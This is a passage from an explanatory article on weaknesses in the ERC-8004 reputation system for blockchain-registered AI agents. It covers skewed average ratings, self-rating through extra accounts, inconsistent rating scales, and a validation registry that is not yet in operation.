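An agent with ten ratings averaging 20 can reach an average of 95 with one rating of 845. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. The protocol stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can easily open another account.

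Average ratings can be meaningless even without manipulation. Some reviewers rate agents from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100 under the same label, and 730 entries on Base recorded revenue. The protocol's designers deliberately left the format open. They warn against averaging all ratings and expect other services to select trustworthy reviewers. This would require a system for rating reviewers, which Xiong and colleagues found doesn't exist yet.

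Reviewers also rarely linked their ratings to a transaction that others could verify. They could attach proof of payment, but this would show only that the buyer paid, not that the seller delivered. A record of commitments could show what the seller promised, whether the buyer paid, and whether the carrier had the goods by the deadline. An owner could still build a good record by trading with itself, but it would have to pay for real shipments or find a carrier willing to falsify its log.

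ERC-8004's designers planned a separate registry for independent checks of an agent's work. Validators could repeat the work with their own money at stake, verify a cryptographic proof that the agent ran a particular computation, or use secure hardware to confirm what the agent ran. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) describes this registry as "not yet meaningfully populated", and Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed version in operation by mid-May. Even once it is running, these methods will work better for agents that sell calculations than for agents that sell goods, because a validator can repeat a calculation but would have to visit a warehouse to count stock.
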